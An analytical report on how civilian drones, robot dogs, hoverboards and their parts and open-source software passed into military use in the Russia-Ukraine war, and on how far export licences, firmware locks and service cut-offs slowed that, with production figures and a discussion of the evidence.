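# Civilian robots in military use: how the technology moves and what has slowed it

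## Civilian robots, their parts, and the points where a transfer can be stopped

A civilian robot is a motorized machine that senses its surroundings, moves through them, and is sold to filmmakers, farmers, factories, laboratories or hobbyists. The most common is the camera drone, a small aircraft with four propellers (a quadcopter) that a pilot steers from the ground. Ground robots move on wheels, tracks or legs, and include four-legged "robot dogs" and two-legged humanoids. Armies use camera drones in combat in enormous numbers and have begun to test legged robots. Trade officials call such goods dual-use items, a term for any product, part, software or knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

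A transfer is the movement of a civilian robot, or a part, design or program from one, into military use. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have relied on transfers daily. Governments and companies have tried to limit them with export licences (government permission, given case by case, to send a listed item abroad), refusals to sell, and restrictions in the machines' software. Some of these measures delay the armies and raise their expenses, while others barely do either. How much a measure hinders them depends a good deal on what the machines consist of.

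### What a drone or ground robot consists of

*Mapping America's Domestic Drone Supply Chain* (War on the Rocks, 2026) sorts the parts of a typical quadcopter into eight groups: airframe, rotors and motors, battery, camera, datalink, navigation, flight stack and payload. The payload, which is whatever the drone carries, can change from a crop sprayer to a grenade while much of the rest stays the same. In *Drones*, a paper for the London defence institute RUSI, Tollast (2025) traces the motors and speed controllers on Ukraine's heavy bomber drones to a Shenzhen supplier that had toughened them for farm work.

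Builders cut the frame from carbon fibre sheet or mould it from plastic. Each propeller has its own electric motor. Small drones use brushless motors, in which switching the current between fixed copper coils turns a ring of permanent magnets around them. The magnets are an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron, which is far stronger for its weight than ferrite, the cheap alternative. *The Drone Supply Chain War*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, puts the magnets in one small motor at 5 to 15 grams. China makes about 90% of the world's sintered magnets, the kind that factories press from powder and bake. Electric cars, wind turbines and airliners need the same alloy, so drone makers compete for it with much bigger buyers.

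An electronic speed controller uses power transistors to feed current to the motors. *Building the Arsenal*, a study by Ukraine's Snake Island Institute of where the country's drone makers get their parts, lists Chinese transistors at 20 to 30 cents apiece in bulk and German or American equivalents at $1 to $1.50 retail. Ukrainian workshops build their battery packs from lithium cells made by Samsung and other large producers. Radios carry the pilot's commands to the drone and video back. Ukraine's drones of early 2022 used Chinese radio modules on the 2.4 and 5.8 gigahertz bands, which home Wi-Fi also uses. Some of their cameras were taken from GoPro-style action cameras.

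The flight controller is the small computer board that keeps the drone stable and carries out the pilot's commands. It reads gyroscopes, accelerometers and a satellite receiver, calculates speed and heading, and sends signals to the speed controllers. Its processor is often an STM32 from the European firm STMicroelectronics, a general-purpose chip with many civilian uses. Some drones carry a second, more powerful computer between the camera and the flight controller, which lets them recognise a target or navigate without a radio link. On some Russian drones this is an Orange Pi, a cheap Chinese board popular with hobbyists. Firmware is the built-in software that runs a device's hardware. Makers also use it to impose a firmware lock, such as a height cap or a no-fly zone.

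A 2020 teardown showed how ordinary these parts are. The Japanese newspaper group Nikkei and the Tokyo research firm Fomalhaut took apart a Mavic Air 2, then the newest low-end camera drone from DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market. KrASIA's *Teardown of DJI drone reveals secrets of its competitive pricing* reports that about 80% of the 230 components were of kinds also used in smartphones and personal computers, and that the satellite receiver used smartwatch parts. Only the chips controlling the propellers were exclusive to drones. The components together were worth around $135, in a drone that sold for about $750. Many of the other chips came from American firms, according to DroneXL's *DJI Mavic Air 2 teardown reveals many parts made in the USA* (2020). An official who wants to keep such a chip from an army has to identify the military buyer among the many phone and computer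 makers ordering the same chip.

Ground robots use wheels, tracks or jointed legs instead of propellers. Each powered joint needs an actuator, a motor with its gearing, so a walking robot depends even more on motors and magnets than a drone does. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) reports that the $1,600 Go2 robot dog helped its Chinese maker, Unitree, dominate the world market. Unitree also supplies the neck and leg motors for a robot of Olaf, the snowman from Disney's *Frozen*, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited by DroneXL (2026). Ghost Robotics, which sells robot dogs to American special forces, moved its motor supply from China to South Korea but still finds it hard to get rid of Chinese magnets, its founder told Martina.

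### Five routes into military use

1. Used as sold. Ukrainian units flew thousands of DJI Mavic camera drones on the approaches to Kyiv in 2022, Tollast reports, citing the Ukrainian charity Come Back Alive.
2. Modified. In September 2023 US Marines fixed a rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1 robot dog for an exercise, according to Martina.
3. Built from civilian parts. Workshops in both countries assemble FPV drones (small, fast drones flown through their own camera, derived from racing drones) out of Chinese components, some for less than $500 by Tollast's account.
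4. Copied from a product or a publication. In October 2022 the Russian arms maker Almaz-Antey announced the Dobrynya, an FPV drone that observers widely take for a Chinese racing model with extra waterproofing.
5. Reused software. In June 2025 Ukraine struck bombers at air bases deep inside Russia with drones that navigated by ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for hobbyists, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025).

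One weapon can combine several of these. The drones in the June 2025 strike were probably altered commercial FPV drones, with parts and software from the hobby market. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* quotes Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's creators, who wrote below the footage, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago."

Who can stop a transfer depends on the route. One company makes the Mavic and can at least decide whom to supply. An FPV drone uses parts from a dozen suppliers, who may not know what their customer is building. A copied design may be made in the army's own country, where requiring an export licence for the original comes too late to prevent production.

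Military research also feeds into cheap civilian products, which can then reach other armies. Between 2010 and 2020 the US Army funded a robotics programme that brought universities and companies together, and the researchers published their findings openly. In 2018 Ben Katz of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a member university, published a master's thesis describing the actuators of a small robot called Mini Cheetah. He told Martina that within six months he found Chinese companies making copies that anyone could buy online. Researchers from the programme say that Unitree's robot dogs draw on the same work, though the company says it developed its motors independently. Chinese state television has since shown Unitree's robots on exercises with Chinese troops.

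### Where someone can intervene

A control point is a place in the supply chain where someone can refuse a transfer, delay it or raise its price. There are seven, from ore to finished machine and beyond.

| Control point | Who can act there | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | Governments of countries that refine them | Require licences for magnets, graphite or germanium, or withhold them |
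| Parts | Part makers, distributors, customs officers | Refuse orders, ask who the end user is, hold parcels |
| Finished product | Robot makers, dealers, governments | Stop sales to a country, blacklist a buyer |
| Firmware | The robot's maker | Cap height or range, close off areas, push updates |
| Online service | Operators of satellite, mobile and cloud services | Disconnect a user or a region |
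| Software licence | The program's authors | Forbid military use in the terms |
| Research publication | Researchers, funders, journals | Delay a design or leave out details |

Controls early in the supply chain affect the most machines but also do the most harm to other industries. CSIS identifies refining as the choke point for battery materials, since China processes roughly two-thirds of the world's lithium and more than 70% of its graphite for battery anodes. A government that cut off those materials to stop drone production would also cut off carmakers.

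Further down, the strength of a control point depends on whether the buyer has an alternative, which has little to do with how advanced the part is. The European STM32 processor runs many flight controllers, but a Chinese competitor now makes a comparable chip, so an army that lost access to the STM32 could switch. The simpler AT7456E chip overlays speed, height and battery level on the pilot's video. According to Snake Island Institute, only Chinese factories make it, and Western alternatives cost much more and are harder to integrate. Whoever controls its supply therefore has more leverage over a maker of cheap FPV drones than a processor company does.

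Firmware and online services are the only points at which the company can still act after the sale. A published paper or an open-source program can't be recalled once people have copied it, so anyone who wants to stop its spread has to act before release. Few want to, and none of the American roboticists who spoke to Martina argued for keeping such research secret.

### What it means to slow a transfer

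A control slows a transfer if the army ends up with fewer units, pays a higher price, waits longer, or gets a machine that performs worse. One control can do all four. If a government requires licences for motor magnets, a motor factory may run out and deliver fewer motors. It may buy from suppliers outside China, whose magnets cost ten times as much by the estimate one expert gave Tollast. It may have to wait for customs approvals, which Snake Island Institute found can delay each shipment by weeks under China's 2025 licensing rules. Or it may use ferrite magnets instead and sell a heavier, weaker motor.

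Each of these has to be compared with what would have happened without the control. A simple before-and-after comparison can overstate or understate the control's effect. If magnet prices rise in a month when carmakers are stockpiling magnets, part of the rise would have happened anyway. Ukraine's drone output grew steeply while China was tightening its rules, but this does not prove that the rules failed, because output might have grown even faster without them.

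A legal or software control can also fail to slow a transfer. The buyer may use a middleman who passes lawfully sold goods to a forbidden user, which is called diversion, and loses little time or money if the middleman is quick and cheap. Users may remove the limit. According to Tollast, by the summer of 2022 both armies were reprogramming DJI drones, mainly to override factory settings such as the height cap. A substitute may be readily available. Or the control may cover a part that was never in short supply. An embargo on motors does not slow a workshop that is waiting for batteries until the batteries arrive.

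Suppose a workshop builds FPV drones for $500 each, including $60 for four motors at $15 each. If a control triples the price of a motor to $45, the drone costs $620, or 24% more. An army with $500,000 can then buy 806 drones instead of 1,000, about 19% fewer, and would need another $120,000 to buy the full thousand.

Now suppose that demand from carmakers would have pushed the price of motors to $20 even without the control. The drone would then have cost $520, and the army could have bought 961 with its budget. The control therefore accounts for 155 of the 194 missing drones, and carmakers' demand accounts for the other 39. If a local factory then offers an equally good motor at $25, nobody pays $45. The drone costs $540, the army can buy 925, and the control has reduced its purchase by 36 drones.

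The $500 figure is realistic. *Small Unmanned Aerial Systems Production by the Millions* (Gonzalez, Rhodes and Bert, 2025), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, gives a figure of $500 or less for a Ukrainian attack drone, including the warhead. Tollast warns that such figures often leave out labour, the pilot's goggles, the ground station or the explosive. The more an army spends on these per drone, the less a more expensive motor raises the total cost in percentage terms.

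### Kinds of evidence

Soldiers, officers and journalists reporting from the battlefield can establish that a transfer happened and what the machine did there. Their counts are unreliable, and they seldom learn what an army tried and failed to buy. Citations, grants and theses can trace an idea from a laboratory to a factory, but they cannot show whether the factory would have developed the technology without it.

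Investigators who open a recovered weapon get firmer evidence, a physical part that reached the front despite the controls. They never find the parts that the controls stopped. Even a recovered part's origin can be uncertain. When Tollast tried to trace chips, he found that many carry no mark of origin and that their datasheets often omit the factory.

Customs records cover whole countries month by month, with quantities and prices, so they are the best source for two of the four measures. They are inaccurate when shippers mislabel goods. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Chinese engines for Russian drones had been shipped as "cooling units", a case that Snake Island Institute cites. Surveys of manufacturers pick up delays that customs data miss. The institute surveyed 30 Ukrainian firms, a small sample from an industry of several hundred, and reported the results in a study in which it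 asks allies to invest in that industry.

Security researchers can test whether a firmware lock can be broken, but a laboratory test doesn't show how many soldiers break it or how long it takes them. The closest thing to an experiment is a sudden cut-off, when a company ends a service on a known date and almost everything else stays the same. Researchers can then compare the days after the cut-off with the days just before it, until the army finds a workaround.

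## Battlefield reports: how camera and racing drones became weapons in Ukraine

### Hobbyists in the Donbas

Ukrainians flew modified hobby drones over a front line eight years before the full-scale invasion. In the spring of 2014, Russian-backed militias took up arms in the Donbas, the country's industrial south-east. Smithsonian Magazine described the Ukrainian army at the time as "basically blind", and model-aircraft hobbyists built drones for it in their garages. That May, a battalion commander, Natan Chazin, and three other men founded a group called Aerorozvidka ("air reconnaissance"). By early 2015 it had more than 20 people and 16 rebuilt hobby drones, according to Defense One's *In Ukraine, Tomorrow's Drone War Is Alive Today* (2015). At Donetsk airport in January 2015, its pilots used an eight-rotor drone to send the army live video of separatist artillery, then watched a shell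 destroy a tank.

Adapting a shop-bought drone took days. One volunteer team needed two days to fit a DJI Phantom, then a popular camera drone, with a Sony camera and extend its range. The Daily Signal puts the cost at about $2,300 per drone, compared with about $30,000 for the Raven, a scout drone of similar size that the US Army flew. Donors paid for much of the volunteers' work, and a group in Chicago also sent Phantoms. At this stage, the volunteers relied on a finished product and their own skill, and nobody had to license either.

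Jamming also began early. The militias had Russian jammers, which drown out a drone's radio link, and spoofing equipment, which feeds its satellite receiver false positions. The militias had already brought down three of Aerorozvidka's drones. Igor Korolenko, a volunteer engineer, designed a larger drone whose autopilot flew it home if it lost the satellite signal. Korolenko told Defense One that, as far as he knew, mortar fire had killed two operators after Russian equipment traced their position.

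Drones were soon carrying explosives. *Game of drones*, a commentary from OSW, a Warsaw institute that studies Eastern Europe, dates the first such use in Ukraine to 2015.

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held large parts of Iraq and Syria, also dropped small munitions from altered commercial quadcopters, most visibly in the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Hoffman, Ekici and Ruth cite it as a group that developed its own aircraft, munitions and infrastructure "without state patronage". It could evidently buy the drones as an ordinary customer, but it lacked a national industry that could mass-produce such weapons.

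As the fighting in the Donbas settled into trench warfare, Russian and Ukrainian soldiers kept experimenting with small modified drones. The Irregular Warfare Center notes that both sides had years of practice with them by February 2022. But they had few drones. Ukraine owned about a dozen Turkish Bayraktar TB2 attack drones and modest numbers of domestically built reconnaissance drones.

### Camera drones, 2022

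When Russia invaded, Ukrainian soldiers and volunteers bought whatever drones the shops had. According to Snake Island Institute, Ukraine imported about 530,000 drones in 2022, 97% of them from China, and made 3,000 to 5,000 itself. The institute concludes that as many as 99% of that year's drones were Chinese, but its figures put the Chinese share at about 96% and the share imported from all countries at 99%. The import count is probably rough because, according to OSW, Ukraine's customs statistics had no separate category for drones until 2023.

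A DJI Mavic let its pilot watch Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometres away. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri based on interviews in Ukraine and NATO countries, lists this kind of reconnaissance as the first of eight phases of drone warfare. Some crews dropped bombs, but more often they found targets for the artillery or guided hidden ground teams in ambushes, according to a February 2024 study by the Washington think tank CNAS. The same study reports that in the first days of the invasion, Russian air-defence crews were under strict orders meant to keep them from hitting their own aircraft, so Ukrainian drones flew almost unopposed. A month later, both armies were losing many drones.

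The Mavic moved from civilian to military use almost immediately because it needed so little change. DJI had designed it for amateurs, with a stabilised camera and live video on a phone or handset. Institutional adoption was slower, most clearly in Russia, whose army took most of a year to adopt a product that Russian civilians could buy before the war. The army had purpose-built scout drones such as the Orlan-10 and a doctrine for using them, and it took up camera drones later than the Ukrainians, many of whom were civilian volunteers with little else to fly. Russia ran low on Orlans during the summer of 2022. That autumn its Defence Ministry began urging soldiers to bring their own commercial drones, and volunteers sent many more. By early 2023 Russia was close to parity, although DJI had stopped selling to either country in April 2022.

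Russian units used truck-mounted jammers against the Mavics. Ukrainian crews responded by adding signal amplifiers, a second battery and antennas set up away from the pilot, and by the autumn of 2022 their drones reached 10.5 kilometres.

### Racing drones and farm drones, from 2023

A Mavic was expensive to lose and could lift only a small grenade. In early 2023 Ukrainian units began to attack moving Russian troops with FPV drones that carried a warhead and exploded on impact. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) describes these drones as a response to a shortage of artillery shells. Racing hobbyists had always built their machines from separate parts, so a workshop could order motors, frames and cameras and assemble as many drones as the supply of parts allowed. Russian troops were copying the method by that summer,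 at most about half a year later.

Armies needed hobby pilots' skills as well as their parts. A Mavic hovers when the pilot lets go of the controls, but a racing drone needs constant steering, which hobby pilots had spent years learning to do through goggles. Armies had to teach it to thousands of people. Kostiuk and colleagues count hundreds of thousands of soldiers who have received technical training from charities including Come Back Alive, the Prytula Foundation and Dignitas, and conclude that nobody can shorten the training. A British officer told Tollast that FPV drones may have a high accident rate for the same reason. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) argue that the drones are almost secondary and that the results come from "the crew", their term for the soldiers, volunteers, charities and drone schools. If they are right, controls on goods miss a large part of the transfer, because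 licensing the export of motors does not control the spread of piloting skills.

Large multirotor bombers that carry 20 to 40 kilograms draw on farming technology. Russian soldiers call them "Baba Yaga", after the witch of Slavic folklore. They resemble crop sprayers, which also have to lift a heavy load and return, and they use the toughened farm motors that Tollast traced to Shenzhen. Kostiuk and colleagues list the type among the developments of 2024, but Ukrainians were already dropping bombs from a multirotor called the R18 in the first days of the invasion. Crews now also use the large drones to take ammunition and food to the front.

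### How a workshop revises a drone

An FPV drone consists of separate boards and motors on a frame, so its builder can replace one part at a time. If a new jammer blocks the frequencies that a unit's drones use, the crews find out the same day because their video repeatedly cuts out at the same spot. They tell the workshop, which fits a different radio to the next batch, and the crews report back, usually by phone message, on whether it works. Tollast attributes Ukraine's tactical innovation to this flexibility rather than to any particular design, since one basic machine can attack, scout, carry supplies or relay a signal. A sealed camera drone is harder to adapt, and its owner often depends on someone who can alter its firmware.

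Direct contact between crews and builders worked because military units also paid builders directly. In 2023 dozens of tiny workshops made flight controllers and wiring and sold them to brigades. Cities returned 10% to 100% of the income tax they collected to the military units registered there, which used it to buy drones. The government redirected the tax to the central budget around the end of the year. Snake Island Institute estimates this and other city spending at hundreds of billions of hryvnias, but most of that cannot have gone to drone makers, whose combined revenue in 2023 was about 44 billion by OSW's figures. Brave1, the state's defence-technology agency, had also given out 135 grants by the end of 2023, worth $2.3 million in total, or about $17,000 each. This way, a design could go from concept to combat trial within weeks. CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* also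 credits Ukraine's decision to let units do their own buying.

Ukraine's drone forces operate more than 250 models, many from home workshops, with different parts and uneven quality. In December 2024 the government began to require certificates and expert assessments for each model, which slowed purchases. OSW adds that the paperwork opened the process to corruption. In June 2025 the Defence Ministry launched an online platform that again lets brigades in key sectors order FPV drones themselves, from a dozen or so approved makers. The certification delay came only months after China had tightened its limits on drone parts, so any estimate of the effect of the Chinese limits has to separate the two.

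Russian engineers have their own feedback loop, and each side takes apart the other's machines and copies what works. Kostiuk and colleagues judge that Russia is faster at moving a proven design into mass production. They also warn that a tactical lesson can be out of date within weeks, so their own lessons may be too.

### Ways around the jammer

During 2023, jammers shrank from truck-sized systems to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms that a soldier or vehicle could carry. Estimates cited by OSW suggest jamming stopped up to 75% of all drones on both sides in 2024. Better radios help for a while, but engineers also tried to do without the radio by running a cable to the drone or letting it fly the last stretch on its own.

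A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass fibre from a spool as it flies. The pilot's commands and the video pass along the fibre, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect, and the pilot can follow a target into a building. These drones are heavier, clumsier and more expensive than radio-controlled ones, and they carry smaller warheads. Optical fibre is an ordinary telecommunications product, and about 90% of the fibre on the market comes from China. Some anti-tank missiles of the 1960s were also steered through a trailing line.

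Ukraine tried fibre-optic drones first, but Russia was the first to use them widely. Kostiuk and colleagues date the first Ukrainian trials to 2022 and OSW dates them to 2023, but both say little came of them. According to OSW, the army set fibre aside in favour of machine vision. Russia brought its first fibre-optic drones to the front in the summer of 2024 and used them in large numbers from early 2025, when they helped push Ukrainian troops out of Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine, having lost at least a year, tested its own again in March 2025 and delivered the first to its army in April. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia doubles fiber-optic drone production in 2025, ISW says* (2025) reports that the head of a Russian drone centre later claimed an output of more than 50,000 a month, though he has good reason to exaggerate.

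Drones need software to fly without a pilot's signal, and software is the oldest civilian contribution. In 2014, Aerorozvidka's 16 drones ran on either NAZA, a closed autopilot from DJI, or Pixhawk, an open design from hobbyists. An open-source autopilot can already keep an aircraft level, estimate its position and follow a planned route, so a small team can build on years of other people's work and rewrite whatever doesn't suit it. In 2025, Ukraine used ArduPilot, which came from the same hobby community, in its strike on Russia's bomber bases. By then, according to KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025), Ukrainian firms had moved from off-the-shelf components to their own systems for communications, navigation and autonomy. Outsiders can hardly tell which code in these systems is borrowed and which is new.

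Machine vision steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming is worst. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and a small computer on the drone then compares each new video frame with the last to keep the target in the centre and steer towards it. The methods are civilian in origin, and free software that finds cars and people in a picture has long been available to download. It is hard to establish how much of this software either side uses on its drones, because arms makers rarely publish their code and strike videos don't show which program did the steering.

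Kostiuk and colleagues call machine learning the tactical game-changer of 2025 and report that even modest aiming software raised hit rates against moving vehicles in 2024. In late 2025, OSW considered the technology not yet ready for wide use because the cameras sent too poor a picture and the software could not reliably choose the weak spot on a tank. The two views are closer than they seem, since the Ifri study also finds that most working applications are narrow, such as tracking a target or correcting a route, and that people still decide whom to attack. Some of the study's interviewees build or operate these systems and may be biased in their favor.

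### Casualty claims, hit rates and video

Nearly every figure for drones' effectiveness comes from one of the armies. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council attributes 60% of Russian losses to FPV drones. OSW cites a figure of 70 to 80% of Russian casualties for drones of all kinds, and Kostiuk and colleagues give a similar share for the front as a whole, up from less than 10% in 2022. Drones' share has surely risen, since soldiers on both sides now move in groups of two or three and tanks stay kilometres behind the line. The exact shares are less certain. Drones film their strikes, unlike shells, so a soldier hit by both is likely to be counted as a drone casualty.

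Reported success rates seem to contradict one another because they measure different things. OSW repeats a figure that the accuracy of Ukrainian drones rose from 30% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, but also estimates that 60 to 80% of FPV strikes fail to destroy their target, partly because of added armour. The 70% can only refer to drones that got as far as an attack, because jamming stopped up to three-quarters of those launched that year. Multiplying these percentages therefore doesn't show how many drones it takes to destroy a vehicle.

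Both armies publish thousands of strike videos, nearly all of successful attacks. The CNAS study therefore uses them only to show that a certain type of drone attacked a certain type of target in a given phase of the war, and not to judge how often such attacks succeed. Human-rights investigators match similar footage to a street and a date and question survivors. This can confirm a particular attack and sometimes identify the make of the drone. But investigators choose cases for the harm to civilians, so these cases cannot show how common that make is at the front.

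In interviews, people can explain what the films don't show, such as why a unit changed its radios. But interviews also have gaps. Some Ukrainian companies refused to talk to Kostiuk and colleagues or to share technical data, and Tollast had to keep most of his 18 experts anonymous. Interviews at the front may not cover orders that suppliers refused, because few people there hear about them.

### How many drones the two countries make

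Drone output is the closest thing to a measure of how far the adaptation has gone. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* gives officials' totals for Ukraine from 2023 onwards, and *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (Wall, 2026) reports that the Defence Ministry confirmed the 2025 total in April. The 2022 estimate is from Snake Island Institute. The figures for Russia all come from Ukrainian sources and cover only FPV drones. They are taken from Kyiv Independent's *Russia aims to produce 2 million FPV drones in 2025* (2025) and RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026) for 2025, and from *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs* (Romanenko, 2026) for 2026.

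| Year | Ukraine, drones of all types | Russia, FPV drones (Ukrainian estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,000–5,000 | no figure |
| 2023 | 800,000 | no figure |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | no figure |
| 2025 | more than 4 million | 2 million forecast in June 2025; about 4 million implied in April 2026 |
| 2026 | 7 million planned in January | 7.3 million planned |

The Russian column is less reliable. Ukrainian officials doubled their figure for the same year within ten months, and a large Russian total would help them when they ask allies for money. But Russia's own statistics also show rising production. Output of drones and related systems grew by 68% on average in 2025 and was 117% higher in April 2026 than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's reading of the statistics, as reported in Ukrainian News' *Russia sharply increases drone production* (2026).

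Ukraine seems to have exceeded its drone production plan for 2026. In July President Volodymyr Zelensky said the country was producing drones at a rate of 10 million a year and aimed to reach 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). In late November Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated that Ukraine had made 8 to 9 million FPV drones that year, not counting bombers, winged drones or interceptors (RBC-Ukraine, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, 2026).

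Officials switch between figures for production capacity, actual production and deliveries to the army. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) relays a ministry statement that its procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. The headline's 370% jump in production is therefore a rise of about 270% in deliveries. *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (Kyiv Independent, 2025) quotes the defence minister as expecting nearly 2.5 times as many in 2025 as in the previous year, which implies that about 1.2 million FPV drones were delivered in 2024. Kostiuk and colleagues put companies' production that year at over 2 million. Purchases by brigades and volunteers may explain part of the difference.

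Ukraine still depended on imports after it began making its own drones. In 2024 Ukrainian companies assembled 95% of the drones supplied to the forces, while recorded imports of drone components rose from $17.6 million to $135.5 million. That is about $62 for each of the 2.2 million drones, barely the price of four motors, so many parts must have entered the country under other customs headings, such as batteries or cameras, or without any record. Ukraine also kept importing finished camera drones, including Mavics, which the army used to find targets for its FPV drones. By OSW's count, it bought nearly 600,000 light camera drones from China in 2024, more than its total drone imports in 2022.

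In February 2026 Kostiuk and colleagues reported that the Ukrainian government could afford only about a third of what the country's arms makers were able to produce. With so much idle capacity, if a missing shipment of parts stops one workshop from filling an order, another may fill it, and the army receives the same number of drones. Higher prices for parts do more harm, because the government can then buy fewer drones with the same budget. However, Powers notes that 15.4 billion euros of the EU defence support available to Ukraine until the end of 2026 was still unspent in October. If much of it goes into drone orders, the supply of parts could again limit how many Ukraine can build.

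## Battlefield reports: cargo robots, robot dogs and humanoids

### From hoverboards to cargo robots

Volunteers built ground robots as well as drones for the Donbas war. DFRLab's *#MinskMonitor* (2018) describes a combat robot called the Hunter. Its makers said two had carried out missions at the front since January 2017. Few units adopted such robots. In Zakharchenko's *Inside a Secret Workshop Near Kharkiv, Ukrainian Soldiers Build Robots* (2026), a soldier of Ukraine's Khartia Brigade recalls, "In 2022, we didn't have them," and adds that there was no need for them.

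Cargo robots are needed because FPV drones now attack anything that moves within 10 to 15 kilometres of the front, an area soldiers call the kill zone. Pickups and armoured vehicles can seldom get supplies through it. In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*, a director at the Ukrainian maker RoverTech says that taking 500 kilograms to a position can require ten soldiers carrying 40 to 50 kilograms each, whereas one robot can carry the whole load and make several trips in a night.

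Some of the first machines were made from toys. The Armourer's Bench's *Russia's Secret Weapon* (2025) traces the military use of the hoverboard, a self-balancing board with an electric motor for each wheel. From March 2023, workshops on both sides turned hoverboards into small remote-controlled carriers for supplies, smoke generators or explosives. Russian groups asked the public for old and broken ones, and one foundation built six robots from 17 hoverboards. Export licences can't prevent the conversion of hoverboards that people already own. It is unclear how well these robots worked, because most of the evidence is videos from the groups that built them, which show explosions but seldom the damage.

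Larger cargo robots took longer. The 800-kilogram Odyssey was still a prototype in July 2024, when MPR News' *Ukrainian startups are creating a low-cost robot army to fight Russia* described it standing in a cornfield.

### What Ukraine's mission counts measure

Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted about 2,900 ground-robot missions in November 2025, according to dev.ua's *The Defense Forces completed over 9,000 missions using NRC in March* (2026). Monthly missions rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to 16,664 in June (LB.ua, *Defence Ministry*, 2026) and reached a record 31,398 in October (Farrell, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, 2026). The vast majority are simple supply runs, but robots also evacuate the wounded, lay and clear mines, and attack.

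These counts come from a reward scheme. Units log each successful mission in Delta, the army's battlefield software, and earn points to spend on drones and other equipment. They therefore have a good reason to log every success, but the total leaves out robots that never arrived. Delta has also accepted supply and evacuation missions only since late 2025, so part of the early rise may come from units that already had robots and began reporting their missions. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* (2026; UGV stands for unmanned ground vehicle) gives the number of units using robots as 117 in January and 230 in June. Missions per unit rose only from about 64 to 72, so nearly all the growth in the first half of the year came from additional units.

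Aerial drones still carry out far more missions than ground robots. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, reported over 437,000 aerial missions for June (*UAVs carried out more than 437,000 combat missions in June*), or about 26 for each ground mission.

In April 2026 Ukraine's then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the ministry would contract 25,000 ground robots in the first half of the year, more than twice the 2025 total. Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026) quotes his goal of having robots do all front-line supply. The target for the whole year was more than 50,000. By the summer the ministry had contracted a little over 22,000, all Ukrainian-made, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start of 2026* (2026). Far fewer had reached the front. By mid-May, units had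 placed over 3,000 orders through the state's online marketplace and received just over 1,000 robots.

A tax rule caused much of the delay. The VAT exemption for the army's ground robots expired on 1 January 2026, and nobody had added them to the list of exempt weapons. LB.ua's *UGVs under the spotlight* (2026) cites an industry association's estimate that 20% VAT would cut the number of robots the state could afford by about 17%. Andrei Kushniarou, an officer in the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, told LB.ua that central deliveries stopped and his unit went without robots for four to five months. This makes it harder to tell whether Chinese limits on parts reduced deliveries in early 2026.

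The army also loses robots quickly. According to Kushniarou, a brigade that keeps its supplies moving loses at least one a day, and losing only 30 a month is a good result. He estimates that only about ten brigades use ground robots well. If a hundred brigades each lost 30 a month, they would use up 36,000 robots a year, most of the annual target. Khartia's soldiers say that about 90% of a robot's components survive a typical hit, so a workshop can often repair it, sometimes the same day.

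### Motors, batteries and satellite links

Khartia's workshop makes its own frames and shafts and buys motors, batteries and electronics, often Chinese ones because they cost less. A finished robot costs about $5,500, including its controls. The 115th Territorial Defence Brigade looks for second-hand motors on OLX, a classified-ads website. Its robot, the Pegasus, carries 200 kilograms and costs just over a fifth as much as a factory-built equivalent, according to its builders in *Ukrainian troops develop Pegasus robot capable of traversing swamps and carrying cargo*.

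A soldier usually steers the robot by watching a video feed. Hills, trees and buildings block radio signals to a ground robot much more than to a drone in the air, so Ukrainian units drive most long-distance missions over Starlink, the satellite internet service that SpaceX sells to households and businesses. Most of the fleet therefore depends on a service that SpaceX can switch off, and Kushniarou called the robots supplied in 2025 "rubbish" without it. The robots usually arrive without a Starlink terminal, so the units add one themselves, often along with thermal cameras and a new control board.

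Russian ground robots also contain many civilian parts. *Russian Unmanned Ground Vehicles (UGVs) in the War Against Ukraine* (2026), by the Kyiv research group StateWatch, identifies 32 models, at least 20 of which have seen combat. Their motors, batteries, controllers, cameras and radio modules come mostly from China, and many are the same as those in aerial drones. One maker declared some of its shipments as "quadcopter spare parts", according to Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia's growing combat ground robot fleet* (2026). New companies now make most of the robots at the front, and most of these companies are not under sanctions. The sanctioned makers are mainly older arms plants.

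Building from civilian parts seems to have been faster than starting from a military design. Russia developed the heavily armed Uran-9 robot before 2022. It lost contact with its operator 19 times during trials in Syria and has not appeared at the front in Ukraine. Engineers from Buryatia began work on the tracked Kuryer in early 2024 with support from military bloggers, and at least 50 were in the combat zone by the end of that year.

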